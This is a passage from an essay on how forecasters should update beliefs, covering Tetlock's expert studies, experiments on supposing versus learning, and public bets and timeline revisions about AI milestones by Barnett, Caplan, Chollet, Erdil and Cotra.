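The expert's original probabilities already allow for some of these defences. In the running example, a system passes the test in 32 of the hundred possible futures, and in 16 of those AGI doesn't arrive by the date. In those 16, a forecaster who doubted AGI was right about it but unlucky with the test. Because of those futures, Bayes' rule raises their probability only to 50%, not to near certainty. If they plead bad luck and stop at 35%, they are counting the bad luck twice. The defence about timing has the same problem when a short-timeline forecaster uses it after the deadline passes, because the table for the example already includes four futures in which AGI is coming but no system passes the test in time.

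The sixth defence is about the consequences of a mistake rather than probabilities. A government that prepared for a war that never came may have been wise to prepare, but its analysts should still lower their estimate of how aggressive the other country is. The fifth defence probably commits the expert to more than they intend. If events are so unpredictable that a failed forecast isn't evidence against the expert's view, a successful one isn't evidence for it, and the expert should have given the outcome about the same probability under both views. Yet when hedgehogs were right, they updated by 80% of the required amount.

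That leaves flawed tests, outside shocks and near misses, which can all involve facts the expert didn't have when they made the bet. Suppose the office test from the running example ends with a system that satisfied the judges at 15 firms, one short of a pass. The forecaster might think such near misses make up half of the failures in futures with AGI and a tenth of those in futures without it. A near miss should then leave their probability of AGI at about 24%, not 6%, while a failure that wasn't close should lower it to about 3%.

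Tetlock's experts seldom applied their defences so evenly. Collins notes that they often asked for credit for a near miss, but almost none gave the same credit to people who had predicted the opposite and been nearly right. LeCompte reports that they also accepted information that supported their views much more readily than information that contradicted them. When Tetlock confronted them with this, foxes reluctantly admitted it, while hedgehogs defended it, arguing that challenges to established knowledge deserve special scrutiny.

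Some experts also misremembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had, and remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were. Hedgehogs did this more than foxes. An expert who believes they predicted an event sees no reason to change their mind, so a reputational bet is of little use without a written record.

### The case for the hedgehogs

Tetlock took the hedgehogs' defences seriously and gave them their own chapter. One defence is that experts shouldn't abandon a theory that has explained a great deal because of one bad forecast. Another is that an expert may know better than a psychologist whether a prediction nearly came true. If these defences are right, a scoring system that treats every miss alike would make a sensible expert look stubborn.

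He tried adjusting the accuracy scores to allow for this. Partial credit for near misses helped hedgehogs more than foxes because hedgehogs had more misses, but only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap between them. Extra credit for bold forecasts didn't close it. Hedgehogs used probabilities of 0% and 100% more often than foxes, but they were wrong too often for their successes to make up for it. Both groups disputed results about equally often, so disputes didn't explain the gap either.

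Tetlock also considered the argument that evidence against a well-established belief should meet a high standard. If hedgehogs were following this principle, they would have resisted weak evidence and accepted strong evidence. But they responded less than foxes did to differences in the quality of the evidence against their views.

These checks make it unlikely that hedgehogs were usually right to resist updating, but they don't show that any particular excuse was wrong. A poor forecaster can still be correct that a war or a sudden death upset one prediction. The adjustments also concern accuracy, which is only indirect evidence about whether a smaller update was justified.

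Some hedgehogs said that Tetlock's questions covered too short a period, and that the long-term trends they believed in would eventually appear. A forecaster with long or short AI timelines could say the same about a test with a two-year deadline. Collins points out that the hedgehogs held such different ideologies that only a few of them could be right about the long term. In 2011 the economist John Cochrane again defended the hedgehogs. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that the 2005 book or a 2010 symposium about it had already considered each of Cochrane's points.

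The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes', because extreme errors in opposite directions cancelled out. A reader who follows many stubborn forecasters with different theories may therefore do well even if none of them updates properly. But this would fail if most of the forecasters leaned the same way.

The setting may also have affected the results. Collins suggests that many experts gave quick answers to a survey that carried no serious stakes for them and no risk of public embarrassment. Quick answers would make the original likelihoods less reliable. Experts who published their reputational bets might choose the numbers more carefully, but they would have more reason to defend themselves when they lost.

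### Supposing and learning

When experts update less than they said they would, the mistake could lie in their earlier statement, because people may be worse at judging evidence they imagine than evidence they have received. Tetlock's measure counts any shortfall as the expert's error, which assumes that the earlier probabilities were correct. The argument that a forecaster is bound by an announced rule rests on the same assumption.

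*Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) compared the two kinds of judgement. In its first experiment, 40 Princeton undergraduates looked briefly at decks of 20 cards. Each card had a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other. The students shuffled each deck and drew a card face down. Half the students then saw one half of the card, such as a dog, and estimated the probability that the square was green. The other students saw neither half and estimated the same probability supposing that the card had a dog.

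Bayes' rule gives the same answer whether students see half the card or only suppose they have seen it. The students who saw it were off by 9 percentage points on average, while those who had to suppose were off by 16. In a second experiment, with new students and more lopsided decks, the errors were 13 and 21 points, respectively.

The third experiment is closer to forecasting because the participants had no frequencies to remember. Sixty students answered questions about Bill Clinton's results in states that could have gone either way in the 1992 presidential election. One group saw on a website that Clinton had won or lost one state, then estimated the probability that he had the same result in a second state. Another group only supposed the first result, and a third group heard nothing about the first state. The average estimate was 51% with no information. Supposing the first result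 raised it only to 53%, while learning it raised it to 64%.

The students who learned the result were also more accurate. Their average squared error was 0.18, compared with 0.25 for those who only supposed it. Answering 50% every time would also give an error of 0.25. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the students who supposed the result may have been unable to imagine believing it. As an example, they ask whether readers could predict all their own other opinions if lions turned out to be roaming the neighbourhood.

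The experiments used small groups of students, and different students did the supposing and the learning, so nobody stated a figure in advance and then failed to follow it. The direction of the error also varied. Students who supposed gave answers further from 50% than the others did in the first experiment, but closer to 50% in the second.

Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, ran a larger test, with 450 people in the United Kingdom. A computer chose one of two bags at random and drew a blue or orange ball from it. Participants knew how many balls of each colour were in each bag, and estimated the probability that the ball had come from a given bag. One group saw the ball before estimating. A second group said what their estimate would be for each colour, without seeing the ball. A third group did the same for only one of the two colours.

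People who saw the ball missed the correct answer by 7.2 percentage points on average. Those who answered for both colours in advance missed by 2.4 points more, and those who answered for one imagined colour by 4 points more. Before the experiment, 38 academic economists predicted how the first two groups would compare. Fourteen expected people to be more accurate when they considered both possibilities in advance, 23 expected no significant difference, and only one correctly expected them to be less accurate.

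Participants also reacted too weakly to the evidence. Aina and colleagues describe this with an exponent α. Someone who should multiply their odds by a likelihood ratio L instead multiplies them by L^α, so a perfect reasoner has an α of 1. The estimates were 0.76 for people who saw the ball, 0.70 for those who answered for both colours and 0.63 for those who answered for one. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. If the same exponents applied in the running example, the factor of 4 would shrink to 2.9, 2.6 or 2.4, and the forecaster would go from 20% to 42%, 40% or 37% instead of 50%.

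In that example, even people who saw the ball and had no theory or reputation to protect would therefore make only about 73% of the required update. This ordinary caution may account for some of the foxes' shortfall, but it explains much less of the hedgehogs' behaviour, since they updated much more when the evidence favoured their views.

Considering both colours helped only when the two bags were symmetric, meaning that a blue ball was as likely to come from the first bag as an orange ball was from the second. In those cases, people who answered for both colours did about as well as people who saw the ball. With asymmetric bags, they did no better than people who answered for one imagined colour, because they tended to treat the two colours as equally strong evidence.

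The running example is symmetric, since E is 80% likely with AGI and its absence is 80% likely without it, but many real signposts are not. The earlier observation, for example, was 8% likely with AGI and 2% likely without it, so its absence should barely lower the forecast from 20%. A forecaster who made the participants' mistake might announce that they would drop to about 6%, and would then be right to ignore that rule when the deadline passed.

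Forecasters can avoid some of these errors with a calculator. The people in this experiment knew the likelihoods but had trouble combining them, so a forecaster who writes down 80% and 20% and works out the 50% is better off than one who chooses 50% because it feels right. Tetlock computed the required update from the likelihoods, so his experts did not have to do this arithmetic in their heads. But forecasters still have to estimate the likelihoods by imagining a world in which AGI is near and a world in which it isn't, and the students who considered the 1992 election found even a much simpler supposition hard to use.

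Detailed scenarios can make this harder still. When Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 100%. After he divided the question into many detailed scenarios, the total rose to 158% on average and to 209% among foxes, the experts who had responded best to real events. When foxes then adjusted their numbers to add up to 100%, they did not return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. A forecaster who writes a separate rule for every detailed path to AGI could overestimate the paths' probabilities in the same way.

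Philosophers and economists also distinguish learning something from supposing it. Bonanno's *Supposing and learning* argues that revising a belief after receiving reliable information differs in important ways from reasoning about what one would believe if the information were true. Conditionalization treats the two as interchangeable. The experiments don't refute conditionalization as a requirement of rationality, since someone who judged perfectly would give the same answer both times. But they do mean that when a real person's two answers differ, we can't assume the earlier one is better.

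The later answer has a different weakness, because people may shape it to protect views they already hold. The students had no stake in their estimates, but Tetlock's experts had views to defend, and so will a forecaster who has argued for long timelines for years. Such people can judge the evidence better once it has arrived, but they also know which conclusion would embarrass them.

When E surprises a forecaster, both problems would usually make the update too small. The forecaster may have announced too small an update because they couldn't imagine the result, and may now resist the result because it is unwelcome. If they announced 50% but the evidence seems to justify 60% once it arrives, the experiments give them some reason to trust the new figure, but they would give little reason to stop at 35%.

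## Bets on AI milestones and what the losers concluded

People who bet on AI usually write down their terms in public, so they can't easily misremember what they predicted, as some of Tetlock's experts did. But someone who accepts even odds that a milestone won't be reached shows only that they give it less than a 50% chance, which could mean 45% or 5%. Unlike an update rule, a bet also leaves open what they should think about AGI if the milestone is reached, so they can lose, pay and keep the same timeline.

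### Seven milestones

In April 2022, a LessWrong post gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett, who took the short-timeline side against Erdil three years later, thought this was greatly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, he and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They listed seven milestones, and Barnett reviewed each one in March 2023.

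| Milestone | Barnett's view in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| More than 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | Guessing already scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A training run that uses 10^30 operations or would cost $1 billion at cloud prices | Likely if computation kept doubling every six months |
| More than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
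| More than 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Possibly easier than he had been led to believe |
| A robot that handles dishes reliably at close to human speed | Probably still a good prediction |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving system | Not a long distance by the standards of human drivers |

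Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of these milestones would happen by the start of 2026, or at 3:1 odds in their favour that no more than one would happen by the start of 2030. Tomás B. took the first bet for $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the second and risked $1,500 to win $500. To expect a profit, Tomás B. had to give at least two milestones more than a 50% chance by 2026, and Helm-Burger had to give them more than 75% by 2030. Barnett needed only a 25% chance of winning the second bet to break even, and said when he made it that he would probably lose, so a loss wouldn't have meant that his forecast was wrong.

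Commenters disagreed about what the offer implied. One thought that anyone willing to give even odds on such a list must have short timelines. Barnett denied this because he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy. Another commenter objected that a person who gives danger a 30% chance needn't give these milestones a 50% or 75% chance. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so such a person should think them much more likely than AGI.

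The original post's author, who had by then retracted the post, considered only MMLU and APPS likely in the future they had imagined, where AI becomes extremely good at writing software but hardly improves at understanding the physical world. Barnett would have been baffled if AGI was imminent and AI still couldn't drive well or wash dishes. He would have taken progress in robotics as strong evidence of short timelines, while the post's author considered it nearly irrelevant. The bet counted any two milestones equally, so its result could not reflect this disagreement.

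Betting against such a long list was also risky. If each milestone had an independent 25% chance, the chance of at least two would be about 56%. AI milestones tend to arrive together, which lowers that figure, but someone who thinks every item on a list is unlikely can still be wrong to bet at even odds that fewer than two will happen.

### Barnett's timeline moved before he conceded

In June 2022, Google's Minerva model scored just over 50% on MATH. Barnett cut his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one, but moved his median AGI date only a few years earlier. By then he had downloaded the problems and found that many were simple exercises. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, an old and fairly small model. He attributed the surprising result to the dataset being easier than he had thought rather than to language models being better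 at mathematics.

Someone who had bet against Barnett agreed that the result mostly showed what existing models could already do, but didn't think this excused such a small update. They offered him a second bet with MATH removed or replaced. Barnett declined because he had been careless with the first list and didn't want to do the research for another.

Barnett argued that the test was flawed, a defence Tetlock's experts often used, and this had some merit if MATH was easier than it looked. But his opponent also argued that people had underestimated existing models, which would be a reason to shorten a timeline however easy MATH was. Barnett replied that he had already thought models could solve simple problems, but he hadn't published a probability for that beforehand, so nobody could check his claim.

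In December he made a much larger revision. *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022) gave a median of 2047 for transformative AI, defined as growth in world output of more than 30% in a year or something equally significant. He later said that his median had previously been around 2070. He now thought language models were much closer to reliable reasoning than he had believed, and he attributed his error to ignorance rather than to new abilities in the latest model. His opponent had told him something similar that summer. He also cited a forecasting model he had built, which had a median of 2037, and he now expected regulation to delay AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20, but he didn't list the bet as a reason.

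Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. When Barnett conceded, it wasn't clear that any of the milestones had happened. OpenAI had reported a high average for GPT-4 on MMLU, for example, but the bet required more than 80% on every subject. Barnett expected to lose and didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. In a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he said that his timelines had been "simply too long" and that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones.

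His median was still 2047 after he conceded. For months he had expected to lose, and by conservation of expected evidence, a loss that someone is nearly sure of should hardly change their forecast. Whether he updated enough depends more on how he changed his forecast in 2022, when his chance of winning fell.

### How far losing should have moved him

The bet was supposed to test the claim that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, which implied a date between 2025 and 2029. Barnett had lost it almost three years early, so one commenter argued that he should update again and move towards believing the claim.

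Barnett answered that it depended on what people meant by AGI. For AI that scores very highly on college exams, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years. For AI that radically transforms human life, it had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He thought the mid-2030s were the most likely time for that transformation, but his median was later because war, regulation or other things could delay it.

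The commenter was right that losing favoured the claim, but it couldn't have favoured it by much if Barnett had thought he might well lose. Suppose he gave the claim a 5% chance and gave two or more milestones a 45% chance by 2026. Even if the claim made those milestones certain, losing would raise his credence in it to at most

5% / 45% ≈ 11%

The p/q bound again limits the increase, here to a factor of about 2.2. If Barnett had been 95% sure of winning, the limit would have been a factor of 20, and losing could have taken him from 5% to near certainty, even though the bet's odds would have been the same. He said he had never been very confident of winning, which supports a small update, but he said so only after the bet had started to go badly.

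The calculation covers only what Barnett should conclude from the milestones. He also found that he had reasoned poorly about almost every item on the list, which is a reason to trust his other judgements about AI less. That could justify a larger change, though it doesn't determine how large.

Outsiders also learn little about whom to trust. If Barnett saw a 45% chance of two or more milestones being reached and Tomás B. saw a 55% chance, reaching them would be evidence in favour of Tomás B. by a factor of only 1.2.

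### Caplan's exams

The economist Bryan Caplan did the opposite of Barnett when a bet went against him. He admitted that he had been wrong about AI but didn't concede. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan estimated that at least 95% of new technologies greatly overpromise and underdeliver, and he thought that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. After ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, he bet Barnett $500 in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Caplan would grade the exams, but Barnett could appeal to another economist. Barnett paid his $500 in advance.

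About three months later, a reader gave the same midterm to GPT-4. It scored 73 out of 100, which was well above the 60 needed for an A and would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he concluded. He kept the bet going because he thought he still had a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck.

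The grades Caplan expected imply roughly how confident he was of winning. If each of six exams has a 50% chance of an A, independently of the others, the chance of at least five As is 7/64, or 11%. That gives Caplan an 89% chance of winning, though the real figure was probably lower because an AI that does well on one exam is likely to do well on similar ones. He was therefore fairly sure at first that he would win, and later became fairly sure that he would lose.

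Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his answers in its training data, but friends assured him that it hadn't. A new exam was a better check, and *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90 on his autumn 2023 midterm, where 50 was enough for an A. In early 2025, Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning.

It is harder to tell how much Caplan changed his mind about AI in general. He called the software "the exception that proves the rule" but gave no new probability that it would transform the economy. One reader had already argued that school exams have little to do with the skills that jobs require. If that is right, both the D that had made Caplan sceptical and the later A are weak evidence about the economy.

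In early 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky made a bet that staked their credibility instead of money. According to *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. The gold-medal result of July 2025 favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of at least two. Christiano had set out beforehand what he would conclude if he lost.

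### Failed predictions by short-timeline forecasters

Bets that short-timeline forecasters lost are harder to find, partly because a bet on a milestone can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the deadline. The same is true of the questions in the 2023 study of AI risk. Many of the bets began after 2021 and run until 2027 or later, so the losses so far may make long-timeline forecasters look worse than a complete record would.

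A commenter on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer expected AI to reach all seven milestones by 2024 and was surprised that anyone would bet otherwise. They thought computing power was the only thing still holding AI back. The Olympiad gold came too late, which was enough to make the prediction wrong. This was close to a lost bet, but the commenter hadn't placed one because other people had already accepted the offer. Nobody was owed money, so there was no occasion to ask what the commenter had concluded.

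The limit on Barnett's update applies to this forecaster too. If they were 90% sure that all seven milestones would happen in time, they gave failure a 10% chance, so failure could multiply their credence in long timelines by up to ten, for example from 5% to 50%. Answering that dishwashing robots were always irrelevant to AGI would be the same defence as Barnett's remark that MATH was easy. They would need to say which milestones they had considered relevant and how likely they had thought each was.

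### Bets on AGI itself

People could avoid arguments about which milestones matter by betting on AGI or its effects directly. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan agreed to pay Barnett the value of $2,000 worth of S&P 500 shares if world output grows by more than 30% in any year before 2043. Barnett used the same growth to define transformative AI, so the bet is directly about his timeline. In a similar bet, another sceptic staked $4,000 of an index fund against Barnett's $1,000, which is worthwhile for Barnett if he gives such growth more than a 20% chance.

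That calculation assumes that a dollar is worth as much to Barnett if he wins as if he loses. After AGI, people might be dead, or so rich that a few thousand dollars hardly matter. Let v be the value of a dollar after AGI compared with its value without AGI. A person who cares only about what their winnings are worth will then bet as if their odds of AGI were

v × their real odds

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by a given date, and that money will be worth a quarter as much afterward. Their odds of 1:1 effectively become 1:4, so they will accept the same bets as someone who puts the chance at 20% and expects money to keep its value. If they think money will be worthless after AGI, they should refuse any bet that pays them only then, however sure they are that AGI is coming. Someone who expects AI to take their job may instead value the winnings more than usual,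 and bet as if they were more confident than they are.

One solution is for the sceptic to pay first, as Caplan did in his bet with Yudkowsky on whether AI will end the world by 2030. Yudkowsky will pay him back with a profit if the world survives. The terms, published on Econlib (2017), give Caplan an unambiguous win if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface.

When the sceptic pays first, the bet works as a loan. A sceptic who pays $1,000 now in return for $2,000 in eight years if the world survives is charging about 9% interest a year. A commenter on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer pointed out that people who expect a catastrophe might be able to borrow more cheaply elsewhere. If a bank will lend to them at 6%, its terms are better however likely they think the catastrophe is, because neither lender could collect afterwards. Accepting the sceptic's offer would suggest that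 they wanted to make a public statement or couldn't get such a loan.

There are also few people to bet with. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, a commenter noted that there is no market for such bets, so Colbourn would probably have accepted these terms even if better ones were possible in principle. The odds two people settle on may therefore be far from what either considers fair.

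Bets on earlier milestones reduce the problem because money should still be useful when the bets are settled. But the terms can still be unattractive. Helm-Burger stood to gain 33% on his stake over almost eight years, less than 4% a year, and one commenter thought an index fund would do better. People with short timelines who turned the offer down may have doubted the milestones, disliked the return or, as Barnett suggested, not noticed how easy the benchmarks were.

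Some people accept poor odds on purpose. *A bet for Samo Burja* offers to risk $1,000 to win $100 if AGI arrives within five years. Taken literally, these odds imply a credence above 91%, but the writer chose them to make a small bet interesting. The writer had given up a well-paid job three years earlier to work on AI safety and regarded the lost income as their real bet.

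## How forecasters responded when named observations arrived

A forecaster who has only said that a result would change their mind decides alone whether it has arrived and how much to change their forecast, whereas someone who loses a bet has to pay. François Chollet, Ege Erdil and Ajeya Cotra each named results they were waiting for or said when they expected them, and AI has since progressed fast enough that what they said can be tested. The last date in Kokotajlo's 2023 scenario has also passed.

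### Chollet's condition for language models

In June 2024, Chollet helped launch a million-dollar prize for solving ARC, his set of visual puzzles. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Patel asked him whether he would think language models were on track to AGI if the biggest one scored 80% within a year. Chollet doubted this would happen. If it did, he would want to know how, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memory. He admitted that ARC might have flaws that made this possible.

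Chollet's condition was a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to truly new tasks. He thought any system that could do this and learn new skills efficiently would be on the path to AGI. He didn't say how many cases he needed or how far his forecast would move.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model got a high score on the original ARC puzzles. Chollet wrote on Bluesky on 6 January 2025 that a system that passes ARC has some fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and isn't just using memorised skills. But he called ARC the simplest possible test of that ability, and thought people could learn "rather little" from a pass about how close a system was to human intelligence.

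The first remark is a real concession, because seven months earlier he had told Patel that making language models bigger didn't increase their intelligence "one bit". He moved in the direction he had announced, but he hadn't said how far he would move, so nobody can tell whether he moved far enough.

Chollet's second remark is harder to reconcile with his earlier statements. In the same post, he wrote that failing the test shows a near-total inability to adapt. If failure is such strong evidence, a pass can be uninformative only if people expected it, and Chollet had been sceptical of a pass. He gave no probabilities, but suppose someone gives a 5% chance that the best AI is close to human intelligence and a 20% chance that it will pass. If a failure would lower the 5% almost to zero, conservation of expected evidence requires a pass to raise it to about 25%. "Rather little" might still be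 a fair description of 25%, but it would be a fivefold increase.

He did have one good reason for caution that he had stated in advance. His condition required efficient learning, and o3 reportedly produced about 43 million words and made more than 1,000 attempts on each puzzle. o3 also scored only about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. That fits his view that o3 had only a little fluid intelligence, but he hadn't mentioned a second test when Patel asked what would change his mind.

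### Erdil's median world arrives early

Erdil never said he would update if AI beat his median scenario of November 2023, but the scenario includes dates that readers can check. He expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal in perhaps five years, and it won one in 20 months. He also expected individual laboratories to earn around $30 billion a year within ten years. According to Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualized revenue of $30.5 billion in December 2025, about eight years early, though Erdil's figure was for a single laboratory. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists exploding revenue first among the developments that moved forecasts in 2026.

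Erdil responded before either milestone arrived. In early 2025, a commenter on Habryka's dialogue pointed out that OpenAI had earned $4 billion in 2024 and that AI companies' revenue was roughly tripling each year, which would take it to around $30 billion in 2026. Erdil found this point especially important when he cut his median forecast for remote jobs from 40 years to 30.

Mathematics and revenue were advancing two or three times as fast as he had expected, and dividing his original 40 years by two or three would give 13 to 20. He said he rejected a cut that large because coherence over long contexts, agency and the ability to plan and manage tasks were still "fairly 'on trend'". Some of the ten-year cut he did make reflected the passage of time. His forecast date moved by only about eight years, from 2063 (40 years from late 2023) to 2055 (30 years from early 2025).

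Later in 2025, in an essay published by Epoch AI, Erdil gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work. If he meant the same thing by "full automation of remote work" as before, he had now halved his estimate, a change he had recently rejected. He may have had good reasons, but someone using his earlier comment as an update rule could not have predicted the change, because he hadn't said how much faster agency would have to improve before he lowered his median to 20 years.

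He still thought agency was the main obstacle. In *How to fully automate software engineering* (May 2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argued that AI was better than most engineers at narrow coding tasks but fell far short of replacing them. Engineers had to supervise AI agents very closely, which they took as a sign that the agents lacked some core abilities.

Whether agency has stayed on trend depends on the measure. Kokotajlo, replying to Erdil, cited METR's time horizon, which he recalled as 40 minutes and doubling about every 200 days. He guessed that AI would be able to do a day's work in about four years. If the horizon doubled every 200 days, it would reach eight hours after 3.6 doublings, or about two years, though he also worried that METR's measure might overstate AI's abilities. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. *METR Time Horizons*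 (2026) estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

If the time horizon measures what Erdil meant, his reason for limiting the update is now much weaker, and by his own reasoning he should have shortened his timeline further. But METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, and he could reply that they are weak evidence of how well AI copes with ordinary work. He updated in the expected direction, but "on trend" is too vague to show whether he updated enough.

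### Learning an unfamiliar video game

Erdil's other signpost was an AI becoming decent at an unfamiliar type of video game after an hour's play. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports game results that fall short of this. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Anthropic's Fable model finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which is close to the time a ten-year-old would need but much longer than Erdil's hour. The internet is also full of advice on how to play Pokémon, so the game may not have been unfamiliar to the models.

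Slay the Spire 2, a card game, is a better test because models have had less chance to memorise information about it. In one project, AI agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a harder setting. The agents had help from software tailored to the game.

Cotra suggests comparing how much computation a person and an AI use to reach the same level of skill. She estimates that a child's brain performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, and that a leading model performs perhaps 4 × 10^11 operations for each token, or small chunk of text, it processes. By those estimates, a child playing for an hour uses as much computation as a model processing 9 million tokens, and 50 hours of play is equivalent to 450 million tokens. Cotra concludes that Claude learns Pokémon considerably more efficiently than a child.

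Erdil's condition could be much easier to meet if his "subjective hour" allowed 9 million tokens. But estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain, and the comparison leaves out everything the model learned in training. Erdil's example avoided the second problem by assuming that someone controls which games the system has seen. If a model has read about every kind of game, outsiders can't easily say which kinds are unfamiliar to it. A sceptic could therefore dismiss almost any success, and an enthusiast could count one that Erdil never had in mind.

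### Cotra's benchmarks

Cotra's 2020 forecast for transformative AI centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that date no longer seems plausible. Around the time of the 2023 dialogue, she launched a programme to fund new tests of AI agents, with tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours.

She expected AI to take two to three years to come close to full marks on these tests, getting there at some point in 2026. She thought agents would be about halfway there by the end of 2024, doing 30-minute tasks reliably but struggling with those that take more than an hour. MATH had lasted roughly as long. It was introduced in January 2021, AI got halfway in June 2022, and it took about another year to approach the top. But in early 2025, agents seemed likely to saturate several of the new tests within months, for a total of one to one and a half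 years.

A commenter disputed the evidence from CyBench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. In a government evaluation, OpenAI's o1 had failed all ten attempts at almost every challenge that had taken people more than 40 minutes. Another commenter replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, so a typical expert might need several hours for challenges that o1 could do. The two disagreed about how skilled competitors are compared with ordinary professionals. A forecast stated in hours of human work can be hard to score if it doesn't specify which people are being timed.

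Cotra's timelines became substantially shorter, and close to Ryan Greenblatt's. Greenblatt had placed himself at the geometric mean of Cotra's and Kokotajlo's 2023 views. Their medians for remote jobs had been 13 and 4 years away, which would put his at about seven years. The tests don't account for the whole change in Cotra's timelines, because she had also begun deferring heavily to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, who used the latest AI far more than she did.

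She described her expectations for these tests only after seeing the results, and hadn't said beforehand how much she would change her forecast if they saturated early. Readers can see that she changed it in a sensible direction, but have to trust her memory of what she had expected.

In December 2024, she made predictions for 2025 in a survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the survey had 421 participants, who tended to have fairly short timelines, so the survey is a poor way to compare the two camps. Recent progress on tests had been faster than she expected, but this time she overestimated it on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where OpenAI announced a jump in score from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered.

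She made the opposite mistake about the three companies' combined annualised revenue, predicting that it would rise from $4.5 billion to $17 billion. It reached $30.5 billion. The survey's starting figure may have been too low. If the companies were really earning $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, as a friend of hers estimated, her predicted growth rate would have given about $24 billion. A few weeks after making this forecast, she remarked that AI agents were still useless to her.

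### Ten tasks for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra published new forecasts, including a median of 24 hours for METR's time horizon at the end of the year. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by then, meaning the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed.

METR's result for Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks. The model succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Cotra raised her guess for the year-end horizon to over 100 hours but left the chance of full automation at 10%. She explained that research also needs judgement and creativity, where people still seemed better.

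She also explained that, after the January forecast, others in the field had told her 10% seemed a bit high, and that the new result made it feel about right again. If their comments had lowered her credence, the result must have raised it, even though her published forecast was 10% both times.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a much larger change in response to similar progress. Its author's probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to just under 30%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3. This can be consistent with Cotra's 10%, because faster progress in early 2026 could make automation by 2028 much more likely without making it much more likely within ten months. The author calls these guesses unstable, so the exact factor deserves little weight.

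Cotra had also listed ten tasks, five that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing in 2026 and five that she gave a 20% chance. She reviewed them on 13 August with help from two AI models.

| Area | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Slay the Spire 2, at the level of a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding with 100 guests | Far from done |
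| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
| Designing games | A simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An excellent visual novel or ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | A paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The prediction about a mathematics paper was hard to judge. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that it could write up the work well enough to publish. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she considered the prediction beaten in spirit.

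She estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A simple count doesn't clearly support this. Her probabilities give an expected total of five of the ten tasks completed by the end of the year, since 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5. At an even rate, AI should have completed three by 13 August. It had completed two on a strict count, a third fewer than expected, or four if the visual novel and the paper are included, a third more. Her estimate also reflects how close AI was to completing the remaining tasks, but that is harder for a reader to check. She did the review because of striking news in mathematics, so she was looking at the list when AI seemed especially impressive.

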